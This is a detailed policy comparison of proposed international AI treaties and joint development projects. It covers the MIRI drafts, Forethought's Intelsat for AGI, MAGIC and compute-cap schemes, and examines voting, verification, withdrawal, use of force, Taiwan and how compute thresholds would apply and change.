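### Joint projects without a worldwide monopoly

Later plans for joint development drop the worldwide ban, at least as a legal rule. Forethought models its plan on Intelsat, the organisation governments created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. A group of democratic countries led by the United States would own the project and invite others to invest in it. The project would still aim for a monopoly. Its members would ban frontier training outside it, and non-member countries would get benefits, including a share of the equity, if they stopped their own.

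The project would hire one or more private developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, as contractors and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. A contractor would need the project's agreement instead of a regulator's licence. Any other company in a member country would face a ban, but its exact scope is uncertain. In Forethought's summary, the ban covers all frontier training runs, while the more detailed version mentions only frontier models "for AI R&D". Under the narrower wording, a company could presumably train a large model for another purpose, and its own government would decide whether it needed a licence.

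The project's board would make most decisions by simple majority, and the United States would have 52% of the votes. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, deploying it or choosing the values to train into it, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. Starting a training run is not among the examples of major decisions, so the United States could probably approve one alone.

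*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* does not reserve the largest training runs for one laboratory. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), who include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, instead propose a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that could pool their chips, researchers and data. (Adrien Abecassis, the first author, is not the Abecassis who worked on MIRI's agreement.) The team estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, but thinks the partnership could still build competitive models, partly because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in other countries.

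Since the partnership exists to compete with American and Chinese developers, it doesn't need an agreement that restricts them. Private companies would still answer to their own governments, and the partnership presumably would too. Its computers in Germany or France would come under the EU's AI Act, which does not require permission for training.

Forethought sees such a project mainly as a bargaining tool. Other democracies could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker, unless the United States agreed to share control of its own programme. The blueprint also cites Airbus as a precedent, but proposes the partnership for its own sake.

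Belfield would combine national licensing with a public–private partnership between the United States and its allies. Joint development therefore has to replace licensing only if the drafters also want a monopoly.

### Would the laboratory be any safer?

*A few comments on the proposed treaty*, a LessWrong forum post, welcomes the absence of MAGIC from the compute-cap treaty and calls an exemption from the cap "a very bad idea". Its argument for a cap is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, which is equally true of OpenAI, the American military and an international organisation.

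Hausenloy and colleagues can reply that much of the danger comes from haste. They argue that developers in a competitive market favour unsafe systems because these are more capable and easier to sell. MAGIC would have no customers to win and could stop whenever it lacked evidence of safety. One laboratory would probably also attempt fewer very large runs than half a dozen competing companies, so it would take the risk less often.

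Reserving the largest training runs for one laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), would address haste but not the lack of knowledge about how to build safer AI. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence for the safer kinds of AI that MAGIC would try to develop. They also warn that the research might backfire. If MAGIC learned to get the same abilities from a smaller model, someone could apply the method to the largest models and make them far more capable. Under their proposal, MAGIC would vet results before sharing them, even with member states, but the laboratory would still have the method.

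The MAGIC proposal cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. Under that treaty, countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and industry switched to safer ones. But MAGIC would first have to invent its substitute, using the kind of model it was trying to replace.

How far the exemption increases the risk depends on what causes accidents. A joint laboratory would be much safer than what it replaced if accidents come mostly from companies cutting corners, but it would need its own limit if a careful team could be taken by surprise as easily as a careless one. TAISC sets such a limit in FLOP, and the *Framework Convention* sets one through its top tier. The objection applies most to Forethought's plan, because it would make training runs larger. Forethought accepts that this would speed up AI development, and hopes that a big lead would let the project pause at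 the crucial moments.

MIRI's drafts avoid the problem by having no joint laboratory, but researchers then could not train a new large model to check whether a control method that works on a small one still works at scale. They could study existing large models, but the compute-cap treaty would make even that difficult because it forbids possessing them. Anyone who takes the LessWrong objection seriously might therefore prefer to combine MIRI's ban on new training with access to existing models.

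### Who would control the laboratory?

A laboratory with a monopoly on the most capable AI could become extremely powerful, and so could any government that took control of it. Miotti presents MAGIC as a remedy for concentrated power and, like Cass-Beggs and colleagues, objects that a few technology executives now make decisions for everyone without democratic oversight. The objection is fair, but AI companies have competitors, and governments and courts can overrule them. MAGIC would have no competitor, and the governments supervising it would also want its products.

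Forethought takes the danger of concentrated power more seriously than the earlier drafts do. It tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives, but this danger is among its main hesitations when it compares the project with well-regulated private companies. It worries more about a project run by the United States alone, because one country might end up controlling superintelligence.

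Most of its safeguards therefore protect against the United States. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for all of them. If each leader could act alone, New Zealand could halt a training run that it could not have stopped from starting. Under MIRI's November agreement, by contrast, either power could apparently veto a pause.

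If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders. Nobody could decrypt them without the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. This would protect a stored model well, but the project has to decrypt a model somewhere to use it, and a government that seized the building while a model was decrypted might get a working copy. The government would also have to disable the kill switches before anyone used them, so the safeguards would be most useful if the other members saw the seizure coming.

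Hausenloy and colleagues mention a looser version of MAGIC, in which a network of fewer than ten laboratories would each set their own scientific direction, because a single centre might slow down safety research. The network would also make it harder for one director or host country to take over the whole programme, but a model could leak from more places.

The *Framework Convention* puts the joint laboratory in a safety protocol that Cass-Beggs and colleagues want states to adopt early. They list a protocol against concentrations of power as one of several possible later agreements. They say that governments can pursue several goals at once, but if the safety protocol came first, the laboratory could open before its members had agreed on rules against the abuse of its power.

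## How do the drafts deal with rival states, inside and outside the treaty?

An agency's rules bind only the states that join, whether it licenses private laboratories or runs its own, and some of those states will be rivals. The drafts protect rivals from one another with vetoes, votes or rewards. Most rely on withholding chips and trade from states that stay out, and the two MIRI drafts also authorise force against them. The drafts disagree most over which states should begin.

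### Rivals who join

Under MIRI's November agreement, the United States and China each hold a veto on the council, so other states cannot impose a rule on either of them. The veto also applies when one accuses the other. A government that suspects a violation notifies the suspected state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is inadequate, the council can order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. Any new step requires consensus, so the council could find France in violation but apparently not the United States or China. Either power could also hold up the agency's funding, because the council adopts the budget and only council members pay for it.

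Scher and colleagues would therefore have the United States and China each run its own verification programme, built on its intelligence services. The coalition's technical body would share everything it learns with both, not only the details of declared training runs. Every party would promise not to interfere with the others' satellites and other remote sensing, a rule borrowed from American–Soviet arms control. Those treaties had no council to rule on violations. Each side judged the other's compliance, and its main remedy was to withdraw. The November agreement would work in much the same way for the United States and China. Washington could not get the council to punish China, but it could refuse to approve the next Chinese training run or impose its own sanctions.

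MIRI's annotated treaty, which creates the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), protects its members against obstruction. Eight of fifteen votes are enough to send inspectors to a suspected site in Nevada, for example, even if the United States objects. The host must let them in within 24 hours. It could wipe the computers in that time but would struggle to remove them, because officials may search vehicles leaving the site. The host can still delay an inspection, because it and the state that asked for the inspection must both approve the inspectors. Neither MIRI draft explains what happens if they can't agree on a team.

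It is less clear what a vote against a great power would achieve. The council could call for sanctions, and members could appeal to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members do have a veto. According to the notes on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, those five have reserved seats on the treaty's council because they were also the nuclear powers the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) needed at the start. That is a weak reason for choosing the same five for AI. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply essential parts of the chip industry, would have to win election to the council, while Russia would sit on it permanently.

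The two drafts differ on who controls amendments. Under the ISIA treaty, a single member can block changes to the treaty's purposes or voting rules, although the agency can adjust FLOP thresholds by a majority vote of its council. Under the November agreement, the United States and China can amend the text for all parties. Other parties can suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but if they dislike the new terms, they can only withdraw.

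*A Narrow Path* relies less on either device and more on rewards, such as a share of what its joint laboratory, GUARD, produces. States keep control of their own regulators and secrets, and no rival can paralyse them. But a reward keeps a member in the treaty only while it is worth more than cheating. A critic who examined the plan from China's side expects cheating to become more attractive as China learns to make its own advanced chips, because a self-sufficient country has much less reason to protect its reputation and its access to foreign markets than one that needs imported chips. The critic suggests offering more from the start, including senior roles in GUARD, access to advanced chips with built-in safeguards, and a promise that whoever first builds safe and profitable AGI will share the gains.

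### Secret state projects

A secret military run above MIRI's limits would be a violation, but it could be hard to detect. The notes to the ISIA treaty estimate that intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with about 10,000 H100 chips, might be able to locate one with 1,000, and would struggle to find one with fewer than 100.

At full speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 FLOP ban threshold in about 28 hours, and 1,000 would pass it in 12 days, so a state could break the ban at a site that others might not find. Reaching 10^26 FLOP, though, would take the larger site about four months and the smaller one more than three years. Hidden sites therefore threaten the letter of the treaty more than its purpose, provided its restrictions on research hold. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a cheater would need a much smaller site each year to build the same model.

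Scher and colleagues list several ways to look for secret state facilities. Satellites can detect waste heat and transmission lines, and inspectors could visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that nobody has converted them. Sales records may be the most useful, because even a classified programme probably bought its chips through ordinary suppliers. They thought in 2025 that large secret facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them as they came to see what superintelligence would mean. This is one of their main reasons for not waiting.

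The other source of information is people. Members would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and the treaty would void any non-disclosure agreement that stopped them from coming forward. An engineer who exposed a secret Chinese project could take refuge in the United States, and an American could do the same in China. Neither country's security services seem likely to accept this. The drafters mention cash rewards for informants as an option but leave them out of the treaty, and admit that other governments may see them "as paying citizens to defect". American and Chinese officials could also interview each other's researchers, but the home government may sit in, which would probably discourage frank answers.

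### Leaving the treaty

Both MIRI drafts let a state withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The wording comes from older arms control treaties, but the conditions attached to leaving are new. During the year of notice, the departing state must move its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment abroad, under approved control, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it would still face action by the remaining members if there were credible evidence that it was working on superintelligence.

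This makes sense if a single defector could end the world, but the states that matter most are the least likely to comply. The United States would have to scrap or hand over most of the world's AI computing capacity. A government that wanted to leave in order to race would keep its chips. North Korea left the NPT and tested a nuclear weapon, and UN sanctions did not make it stop. Under the November agreement, the council must also approve the arrangements for any hardware sent abroad, and a departing council member would apparently still have its veto during the year of notice.

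The drafters mention stronger barriers to withdrawal that they left out of the text. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, or require new chips to get regular permission from several countries to keep working. Key data centres could also be located in a third country, which could seize them if their owner withdrew. With any of these measures, a country would lose much more by leaving, but a rival could also shut down its AI services during a dispute over something else, such as trade or Taiwan. A government might refuse to join for that reason alone.

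### States that stay out

India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the NPT and built nuclear weapons, yet most people still consider the treaty a success. MIRI does not think an AI treaty could survive even one such failure, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country. Its drafts therefore treat outsiders more harshly than the NPT does.

Under the ISIA treaty, the agency would normally approve sales of AI chips between members and refuse sales to everyone else. It would control chip-making equipment more strictly, because a factory can make chips for many years, while a chip is useful for only a few. Even for sales between members, it would check whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the treaty. China has long been barred from buying ASML's most advanced machines, and could still be refused them if it joined.

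The agency would also have to authorise and track sales of other advanced chips to outsiders. The treaty defines advanced chips as anything made with 28-nanometre technology or better, a standard manufacturers reached around 2011, and ordinary phones and cars contain them. If the rule covered finished products too, a country that stayed out would depend on the agency's approval for much of its electronics.

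Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries, under ISIA's monitoring. They could not acquire new chips of their own, and members could later cut off the rental as well. These initial terms are fairly generous and give small countries without AI developers little reason to join the treaty quickly. The pressure would fall mainly on states that want to train large models, and it would take a few years to work because they would keep the chips they already had.

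Trager and colleagues would instead have certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Scholefield and colleagues compare this to the EU's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant systems out of the European market. They also cite research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included means of enforcement. The strength of the threat depends on the size of the certified states' markets. If the United States and China were both certified, hardly any AI company could do without access to those markets. If either stayed outside, the restrictions would also be very expensive for the members, and they would not affect a military project that sold no products.

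Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* contains a plain-English treaty for an organisation called Intelsat for AGI, and it offers outsiders more. A country is in good standing if it has not trained a model above 10^27 FLOP without the project's permission and has not attacked members, including by hacking. Countries in good standing would receive part of the profits, access to some of the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. Western governments routinely accuse Chinese state hackers of breaking into their networks, so on a strict reading China would fail the test from the start.

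The promises are also hard to rely on, because they would come from a group of states that expected to control the most powerful technology in history, and no court could enforce the promises afterwards.

### The protective actions clause

MIRI's drafts are unusual in stating openly when members may use force. A member may take "protective actions" on credible evidence that any state or group, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council should come first. After that, the member may sabotage the project, seize its hardware or attack it militarily, as long as these measures are necessary and proportionate. It must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has gone, and it may not use the clause to take territory or change a government. Other members agree not to retaliate.

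The drafters argue that states have always done such things and that writing down the conditions makes abuse less likely. As precedents they cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines a similar theory by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They predict that great powers will attack a rival's data centres, with or without a treaty, before they let it build superintelligence alone. The paper breaks this prediction into three claims and cites critics of them.

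If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, the clause mainly adds rules to something that would happen anyway. But the rules let the member that wants to act judge the evidence itself, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. Under the November agreement, a finding against the United States or China would presumably need the consent of both, so neither would have much to fear from a review. Under the ISIA treaty, a majority could censure either. A state that has not joined would be free to treat a strike on its data centre as an act of war. Many lawyers doubt that the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, on which the clause relies, covers an attack that is still years away.

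The clause could even discourage states from joining. Members must gather their chips in declared facilities, partly so that monitors can watch them, but the drafters note that this would also make the chips easier to destroy. Iran agreed in its 2015 nuclear deal to run its centrifuges at only two sites, and the 2025 strikes hit both.

### Taiwan

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, which Beijing claims and most governments do not recognise as a state. An AI treaty has to cover Taiwan, but Taiwan could not easily sign it. Both MIRI drafts use a solution from nuclear policy. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but has declared itself bound by its principles, and it accepts inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Taiwan could make a similar declaration about AI.

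The comparison fits the ISIA treaty well, because ISIA would have its own international inspectors. It fits the November agreement less well, because American and Chinese officials would do much of the checking, and Taiwan would be very reluctant to let Beijing's representatives into its most valuable factories. Scher and colleagues would have Taiwan accept routine or short-notice inspections but do not settle who would carry them out.

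Taiwan would also need an exemption from the rules on non-members. Read literally, the ISIA treaty would class TSMC as a company outside any member state, so the agency would normally refuse to let ASML ship machines to it. Beijing could avoid the problem by arguing that Taiwan is part of China and so covered by China's membership, but Taipei could not accept this.

Forethought leaves Taiwan out of its founding group, although it chose several of the founders for their part in the chip supply chain. Taiwan could join later as an investor under the name Chinese Taipei, which it already uses in some trade bodies, and might get its shares at a discount in return for providing factories. This arrangement probably makes it easier to invite China too, but it gives the project's most important supplier no part in the founders' decisions.

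### Whom to start with

Most of these plans hope for worldwide membership in the end. They differ on who should write the first version of the rules.

| Draft | Who begins | How members restrain one another | States outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISIA treaty | Any state that wants to join | Majority votes, with five reserved seats | Almost no AI chips; force as a last resort |
| November agreement | The United States and China | A veto for each | Export controls and sanctions; force as a last resort |
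| International AI Organization | A few major states | Certification by the organisation | No trade in AI products |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine democracies | Votes by investment, with 52% for the United States | A share of the profits, or no AI trade |
| Bridge-power partnership | Mid-sized economies | Left to the founders | No restrictions |

The case for starting with the United States and China is that theirs are the companies that could win an AI race. Scher and colleagues think the two countries could together bring in nearly all others by offering security and access to computing for permitted uses, and by imposing sanctions where that failed. Scholefield and colleagues also consider both countries essential to their conditional treaty. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the two agree to ban runaway intelligence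 explosions, where AI systems quickly build ever better AI systems. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. Both governments would have more to gain from Plan A than from MIRI's halt, because AI would keep improving and the economy would grow extremely fast.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the November agreement to a military alliance between former enemies who face an urgent common threat, and argues that this is a better model than the usual comparison with nuclear non-proliferation. The NPT lets five countries keep their bombs, while MIRI's limits would bind the United States and China as tightly as anyone else. The alliance model also helps explain the protective actions clause, since allies expect to fight together. Former enemies have often formed such alliances. In July 1941, for example, Britain allied with the Soviet Union, which had been sending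 Germany oil and grain only weeks earlier.

When Britain and the Soviet Union became allies in 1941, Germany had just invaded the Soviet Union, so Moscow did not doubt the threat. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and either side of an AI agreement could build it. Britain also did not need to inspect Soviet factories to check that Stalin was not secretly creating the danger they had allied against. The wartime alliance broke up within a few years of victory, whereas MIRI's November agreement might have to last for decades. The alliance shows that bitter rivals can cooperate quickly once they are frightened, but the agreement would need arms-control mechanisms to keep them together.

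A reader of *The Coalition* on the LessWrong forum hoped for a less demanding arrangement, in which the United States and China could concentrate on keeping the technology from everyone further behind, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons. Each could compensate its allies with the benefits of AGI and protection from the other camp. This would be easier for the two to accept, because it asks them to restrain other countries before themselves, but the race between them would continue.

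If only two powers started the treaty, every other state would have to live with rules it had no part in making. The two powers would also need the cooperation of countries such as the Netherlands and South Korea to control chips. The ISIA treaty's drafters considered a two-power start but chose the broad version, for a world in which many states already see the danger.

Forethought's nine proposed founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It prefers democracies because it expects them to insist on checks and balances and to make better moral choices about superintelligence. It thinks the United States might agree because Washington would share the costs, secure its supply of chips and keep control of most decisions. If Washington refused, its allies could threaten to withhold equipment or sell it to China.

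China could join but would have little influence. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15%. Together they would have just over two-thirds, enough to pass major decisions even if China bought every share open to later members and every other country outside the founding group voted with it. The structure is meant to be temporary, with a permanent settlement due within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever is sooner. China would have to trust the founders to renegotiate after they had won the race to AGI.

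Whether this start makes racing less likely depends largely on the size of the lead. Forethought wants its project to be able to pause at dangerous moments, but two three-month pauses would use up the six-month lead over China that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025. Bigger training runs and a chip embargo might lengthen the lead, but they would also give China more reason to steal models or attack data centres. Forethought lists cyberattacks, strikes and war among the threats that other countries could make if the United States built AGI alone. China would have nearly the same reason to make them against a coalition that the United States dominated. The offer of profits and access might satisfy a smaller country, but probably not a government that feared losing its independence.

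Abecassis and colleagues propose that mid-sized economies start a joint programme without the United States or China. They argue that these economies now have to choose between depending on American or Chinese models and falling behind. The programme would spare them that choice and strengthen their position in later negotiations over global rules. Abecassis and colleagues also hope that a responsible project would attract scarce researchers and so push other laboratories to behave better.

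In the short run, the partnership would add another competitor at the frontier, which is the opposite of what MIRI wants. It would also be a weak competitor. By the blueprint's figures, the G7 countries other than the United States had about 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, against 1,079,000 for the United States and 231,000 for China. Much of the partnership's hardware would have to come from American companies, so Washington could slow it down by refusing export licences. Washington could also split the group by offering individual members a better deal. Heavy penalties for leaving might help, but they would make governments more cautious about joining.

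The partnership could matter more for the pressure it puts on the superpowers than for the models it develops. If it had good models and controlled part of the chip supply chain, it could offer to limit its own training if both superpowers did the same. The blueprint does not propose this trade, though it describes frontier models as valuable leverage in future talks.

Of the three starts, an American–Chinese agreement would do most to stop a race, since it would cover both leaders. It would also need the most trust, so MIRI's staged version starts with small commitments. Washington and Beijing would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. They would then open secure channels between officials, warn each other before large training runs and exchange confidential reports on their most consequential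 systems once a year. Limits on training would come only in the third stage, after each side had some practice at checking the other's claims. In the meantime, allied democracies or middle powers could organise themselves without either superpower's approval.

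## How would the same training runs fare under each draft, now and after the limits change?

The drafts set very different limits on training compute. The simplest way to compare them is to apply each one to the same three training runs, of 2 × 10^26, 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

### The three runs

The smallest run would produce a model that fits on a laptop. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) the model reads. A model with 4 billion parameters that reads 2 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. A university group with 16 H100 chips could train it in about five weeks.

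The middle run is about the size of DeepSeek-R1's. Scher and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss-120B, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, took slightly more compute, 5 × 10^24 FLOP. They also estimated that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so many companies could already manage a run of this size.

The largest run is harder to place relative to the frontier, because the developers of leading models seldom publish their training compute. At 2 × 10^26 FLOP, it is 20 times the 10^25 FLOP that about 30 models had passed by 2025. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, a company that used 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would use about 10^27 in 2026, which is where Aguirre's ban begins. The largest run is therefore probably some way behind the frontier of December 2026, but this is an extrapolation.

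### Free, licensed or banned

"Free" in the table means the developer needs no permission under that draft, though domestic law might still require it. The table omits ControlAI's 2026 bill, which has no thresholds. Under it, all three runs could start without permission, but the developer would risk prosecution.

| Draft | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^22 | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
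| ControlAI's brief | Licence | Free | Free | National regulator |
| Trager and colleagues | Licence | Licence | Free | National regulator |
| Aguirre | Registration, plus a licence if strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Licence if strong in all three | Free in practice | National authority |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits, if above a threshold still to be set | The same | The same | AI safety institutes |
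| *Framework Convention* | Licence, joint laboratory or ban, depending on the risk | The same | Free or licence, most likely | National body, or the agency's council for the laboratory |
| PauseAI | Ban, unless someone can guarantee safety | The same | Licence | International agency |
| ISIA treaty | Ban | Ban | Licence, automatic after 30 days' silence | ISIA |
| November agreement | Ban | Ban | Dual approval by two rival states | American and Chinese inspectors; the CTB can also deny the run |
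| Compute-cap treaty | Ban | Ban | Regulation, possibly a licence | Home state |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Joint laboratory | Joint laboratory | Free, or monitoring | MAGIC; the home state monitors |
| Miotti, *Taking control* | Joint laboratory | Joint laboratory | Licence, if above the danger threshold | MAGIC; a regulator that it certifies |
| TAISC | Ban | Joint laboratory | Free | Joint AI Safety Laboratory, within the treaty's ceiling |
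| Forethought | Ban outside the project, if it counts as frontier training | Home state's choice | Home state's choice | The project's board; the home state |

The drafts differ most on the middle run. Under ControlAI's brief, it uses only 40% of the compute that would require a training licence, so a British company could start it immediately as long as the model had none of the four prohibited capabilities. Under either MIRI draft, the same run is four times the limit. PauseAI's limit of 10^25 FLOP would allow the run, but its separate rule for models that developers expect to beat GPT-4 would cover it, since DeepSeek-R1 already beat GPT-4 on most tests.

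The drafts can't be ranked neatly from lenient to strict. TAISC bans the largest run even for its own laboratory but leaves the smallest unregulated. PauseAI might in theory permit the largest run, yet its example limit of a billion parameters would send the laptop-sized model to an international agency. The compute-cap treaty has no international licence but starts regulating at a fiftieth of the smallest run's compute.

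Every run in the table is assumed to train a new model. Both MIRI drafts are stricter about further training of models that existed before the treaty, which they ban above 10^23 FLOP. The smallest run would still be legal as further training if it had approval.

### How inspectors would count

Two inspectors could count different numbers of operations for the same training run. Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits (binary digits), and developers often train with the shorter formats, which are less exact but faster. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Taken literally, that definition would leave shorter operations out of the count, which can't be what Miotti and Wasil intended.

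An agency might instead convert by bit length, counting four 8-bit operations as one 32-bit operation. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of its training. If a company trained a model with 4 × 10^24 operations, all in 8 bits, the agency would record 10^24. The ban applies only above the cap, so the run would be legal.

The MIRI drafts avoid this problem. Scher and colleagues kept the definition from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under which inspectors calculate both the actual number of operations and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, then use the higher figure. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as one and a 32-bit operation as two, and a developer gains nothing by switching to shorter numbers.

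Neither MIRI draft is clear about whether successive runs on one model add up. Article IV applies to "any training run", so a developer could train a new model with 9 × 10^21 FLOP, stop, and resume training it a week later with the same amount, without either run reaching the size that the developer's government must report. Most inspectors would presumably call this a single run, but the developer could argue that it was two. Aguirre's plan is much stricter, since it even adds the compute of a larger model if the developer used that model's output for training.

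### Who can move the numbers

The compute-cap treaty has the slowest procedure for changing its limits. Its members would review the cap in Geneva one year after the treaty took effect, and then at least once a year. Article III predicts that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, so the members should expect to lower the cap at these meetings. But the articles on the meetings contain no voting rule, so a state with a large AI industry might be able to block a reduction by disagreeing. The members would also negotiate to create an agency that would take over adjusting both thresholds. Until they finished, nobody could change the thresholds between meetings.

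Both MIRI drafts allow much faster changes. Normally the agency's technical staff propose a new limit and the council considers it. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of cluster that people may keep outside monitored facilities, and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes expire after 30 days unless the council approves them.

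Thirty days is short enough to handle ordinary progress, because if algorithms improve threefold in a year, they improve by only about 10% in a month. The emergency power would matter more after a breakthrough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of average progress. After a similar invention, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would match the capability of a 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP run using the earlier algorithms, and the Director-General could cut the limit to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP the same day.

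The Director-General would first have to notice the breakthrough. Article XIII lets the agency test models that developers train within the limits, partly to see whether the same amount of compute now produces a more capable model. This is sensible because the approved runs regularly show what developers can do with a known amount of compute, but the tests would miss an invention that a laboratory kept secret.

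The drafts differ on what happens on the thirtieth day. Under the November agreement, the United States and China must both approve the emergency change, so either can restore the old limit by refusing. Under Article XIV, the CTB can apparently make routine technical changes unless a council member vetoes them. Read literally, these rules mean that either country, by doing nothing, would let a routine change stand but end an emergency one. Scher and colleagues probably did not intend this.

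Under the ISIA treaty, six votes on the fifteen-member council could be enough to keep an emergency change to the limits, although the drafters' notes mention a simple majority of the council's members, which would be eight. Neither MIRI draft states whether the Director-General could reissue a change that had lapsed. Dismissing the Director-General under the ISIA treaty takes two thirds of the votes, so a determined Director-General with six supporters on the council might keep an emergency limit in place month after month by reissuing it.

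The ISIA treaty also makes it easier to raise the limit for everyone than to exempt one project from it. Two thirds of the council must agree before a hospital can exceed 10^24 FLOP for a medical model, but an ordinary majority can raise the limit if the agency's staff propose it. A government that couldn't find the votes for an exemption would do better to lobby for a higher limit, which would be more dangerous than the exemption. A later draft could fix this by requiring two thirds for any increase.

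The other drafts mostly leave the timing open:

- Under ControlAI's brief, a national AI Safety Board would define the thresholds on scientific advice. It could probably act quickly, but other countries' boards would not have to follow.
- Trager and colleagues would have the International AI Organization revise its standard and each state then change its own rules. The slowest legislature would set the pace.
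- Aguirre's international agency could move the compute limits in either direction, in agreement with the member states. According to Keep the Future Human, raising them would take something like "provable" guarantees of safety.
- In the conditional treaty, the AI safety institutes would revise the threshold themselves.
- Under *Taking control*, MAGIC would set both thresholds.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. At a threefold annual rate, a limit would then drift by about 20% between revisions, compared with 200% between the yearly meetings in Geneva. Domestic laws have usually delegated updates to an official or agency. Scholefield and colleagues list the EU's AI Act, the 2023 American executive order and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed as examples. A treaty can do the same only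 if its members trust the official, and the two MIRI drafts limit that delegation to 30 days.

### Two years of better algorithms

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and each year algorithms need a third as much compute as the year before to get the same result. After one year, a run at the limit would match a 3 × 10^24 FLOP run from the day the treaty took effect. After two years, it would match a 9 × 10^24 FLOP run. To hold capability constant, the members would then have to cut the limit to a ninth, about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

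If the members meet yearly, they have to set each limit low enough to allow for the improvements expected before the next meeting. If they met after one year and cut the limit to 3.3 × 10^23, they would correct only for past improvements, and developers could use the following year's improvements to get three times as far as the treaty intended before the next meeting. The members would need to cut the limit to 1.1 × 10^23 at the first meeting and accept that it would be too strict for most of the year.

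The threefold figure comes from 2024 and describes language models developed up to 2023. The other rates that the drafters cite give similar results over two years. The study that Aguirre uses found an improvement of 2.5 times a year, which would lower the limit to 1.6 × 10^23, and Ho and colleagues' tenfold drop in cost every two years would lower it to 10^23. Progress could be much faster now that AI systems do some of the research. If algorithms improved tenfold each year, the limit would have to fall to 10^22 within two years, and the ban would then cover the whole band in which MIRI's drafts allow training with approval.

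At the threefold rate, the same thing would take a little over four years. MIRI would therefore restrict research on algorithms as well as the size of runs. The limit would not have to fall if the restrictions worked, and it would fall more slowly if they partly worked. The tests under Article XIII would show how much more slowly.

A ninefold cut in every draft's thresholds would change several results in the table:

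- The middle run would need a national licence under ControlAI's brief, because the threshold would have dropped to 1.1 × 10^24.
- TAISC would ban the middle run outright, and the smallest run would move to the joint laboratory.
- Aguirre's ban would start at 1.1 × 10^26, so nobody could carry out the largest run, and developers would have to register the middle one.
- MIRI's drafts would still allow the smallest run with approval, but only for a new model. As further training of an old one, it would be illegal. One more year would take the main ban to 3.7 × 10^22 and end the smallest run altogether.

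ControlAI's case is the most pressing, because the delay has already happened. If training efficiency triples each year, 4 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would achieve about what 3 × 10^25 FLOP achieved in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. A company could therefore train a model well beyond what 10^25 FLOP would have produced in early 2025 without needing a training licence. ControlAI's benchmark tests might catch the model, but only after it was trained.

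Under the compute-cap treaty, lowering the cap can make existing models illegal, because Article II bans possessing or using systems above the cap as well as training them. Suppose a hospital legally trained a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and two years later the members cut the cap to 1.1 × 10^23. The hospital would have to delete the model, even though it would be no more dangerous than before and probably weaker than a new model trained at the lower limit. The MIRI drafts avoid this because they let people keep existing models.

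In most of the schemes, the old limit stays in force when members can't agree. A fixed limit becomes looser every year, so deadlock favours whoever wants to build larger systems. Drafters could reverse this with a treaty that cuts the limit by two thirds each year unless members vote to stop it. If progress slowed, however, the limit could become unnecessarily strict, and a single state could block members from relaxing it.

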